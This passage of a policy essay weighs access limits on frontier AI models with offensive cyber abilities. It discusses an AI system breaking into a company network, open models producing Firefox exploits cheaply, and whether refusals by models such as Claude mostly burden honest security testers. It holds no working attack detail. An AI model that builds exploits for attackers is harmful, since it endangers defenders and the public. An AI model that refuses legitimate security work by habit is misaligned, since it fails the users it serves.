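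The limits also came with stronger models, so comparing attacks before and after doesn't show the effect of the limits alone. Attacks could rise even if the limits prevented many others.

### Useful time or a burden on defenders?

Supporters of the limits can accept that open models will catch up and still argue that the delay matters. Zero Energy resembles a company that has done most of what experts recommend, and Astra got through it for the price of a cheap flight. If OpenAI had sold that ability to everyone in September, attackers would have had it before open models caught up, while companies like this one were still working out how to respond. Such a company can apply for access later, but it can't undo a break-in. Limits also force attackers to use weaker models or to work through accounts that a developer can watch and ban. Each new model starts another period before open models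 catch up, and the first months matter most because defenders haven't yet found the flaws that the model can find.

Critics can accept that the filters work and still object that the limits slow down honest users who need to work quickly. The attackers the NCSC describes don't need Astra, because they exploit familiar weaknesses. They can download a model that rarely refuses, while an honest tester waits for approval and a volunteer maintainer gives up. The security leaders who signed the June open letter made much the same complaint about the ban on Fable 5. Z.ai says that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, and both groups can run GLM-5.3 as easily as a criminal can. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the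 US, as accepting that these abilities can no longer be reserved for well-meaning users.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He had reasoned that little seemed to change after GLM-5.3 reached the same level. He expected more incidents as the existing risk accelerated, but no sudden jump. After a run of critical disclosures that people called "Black October", he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it.

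His comparison is weaker than it looks, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months fixing flaws with Mythos Preview. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of those fixes. That delay may partly explain the calm that followed GLM-5.3. Attackers may also need time to put a new tool to use, in which case a month of calm is weak evidence either way.

The argument for buying time is strongest for tasks that no open model can do, such as breaking into a network like Zero Energy. It is much weaker for tasks like the Firefox exploits, which GLM-5.3 could produce for about $1,000. If Claude refuses to build such an exploit for an unvetted maintainer, the refusal still stops people who can't set up an open model, but it no longer does much to stop a competent criminal.
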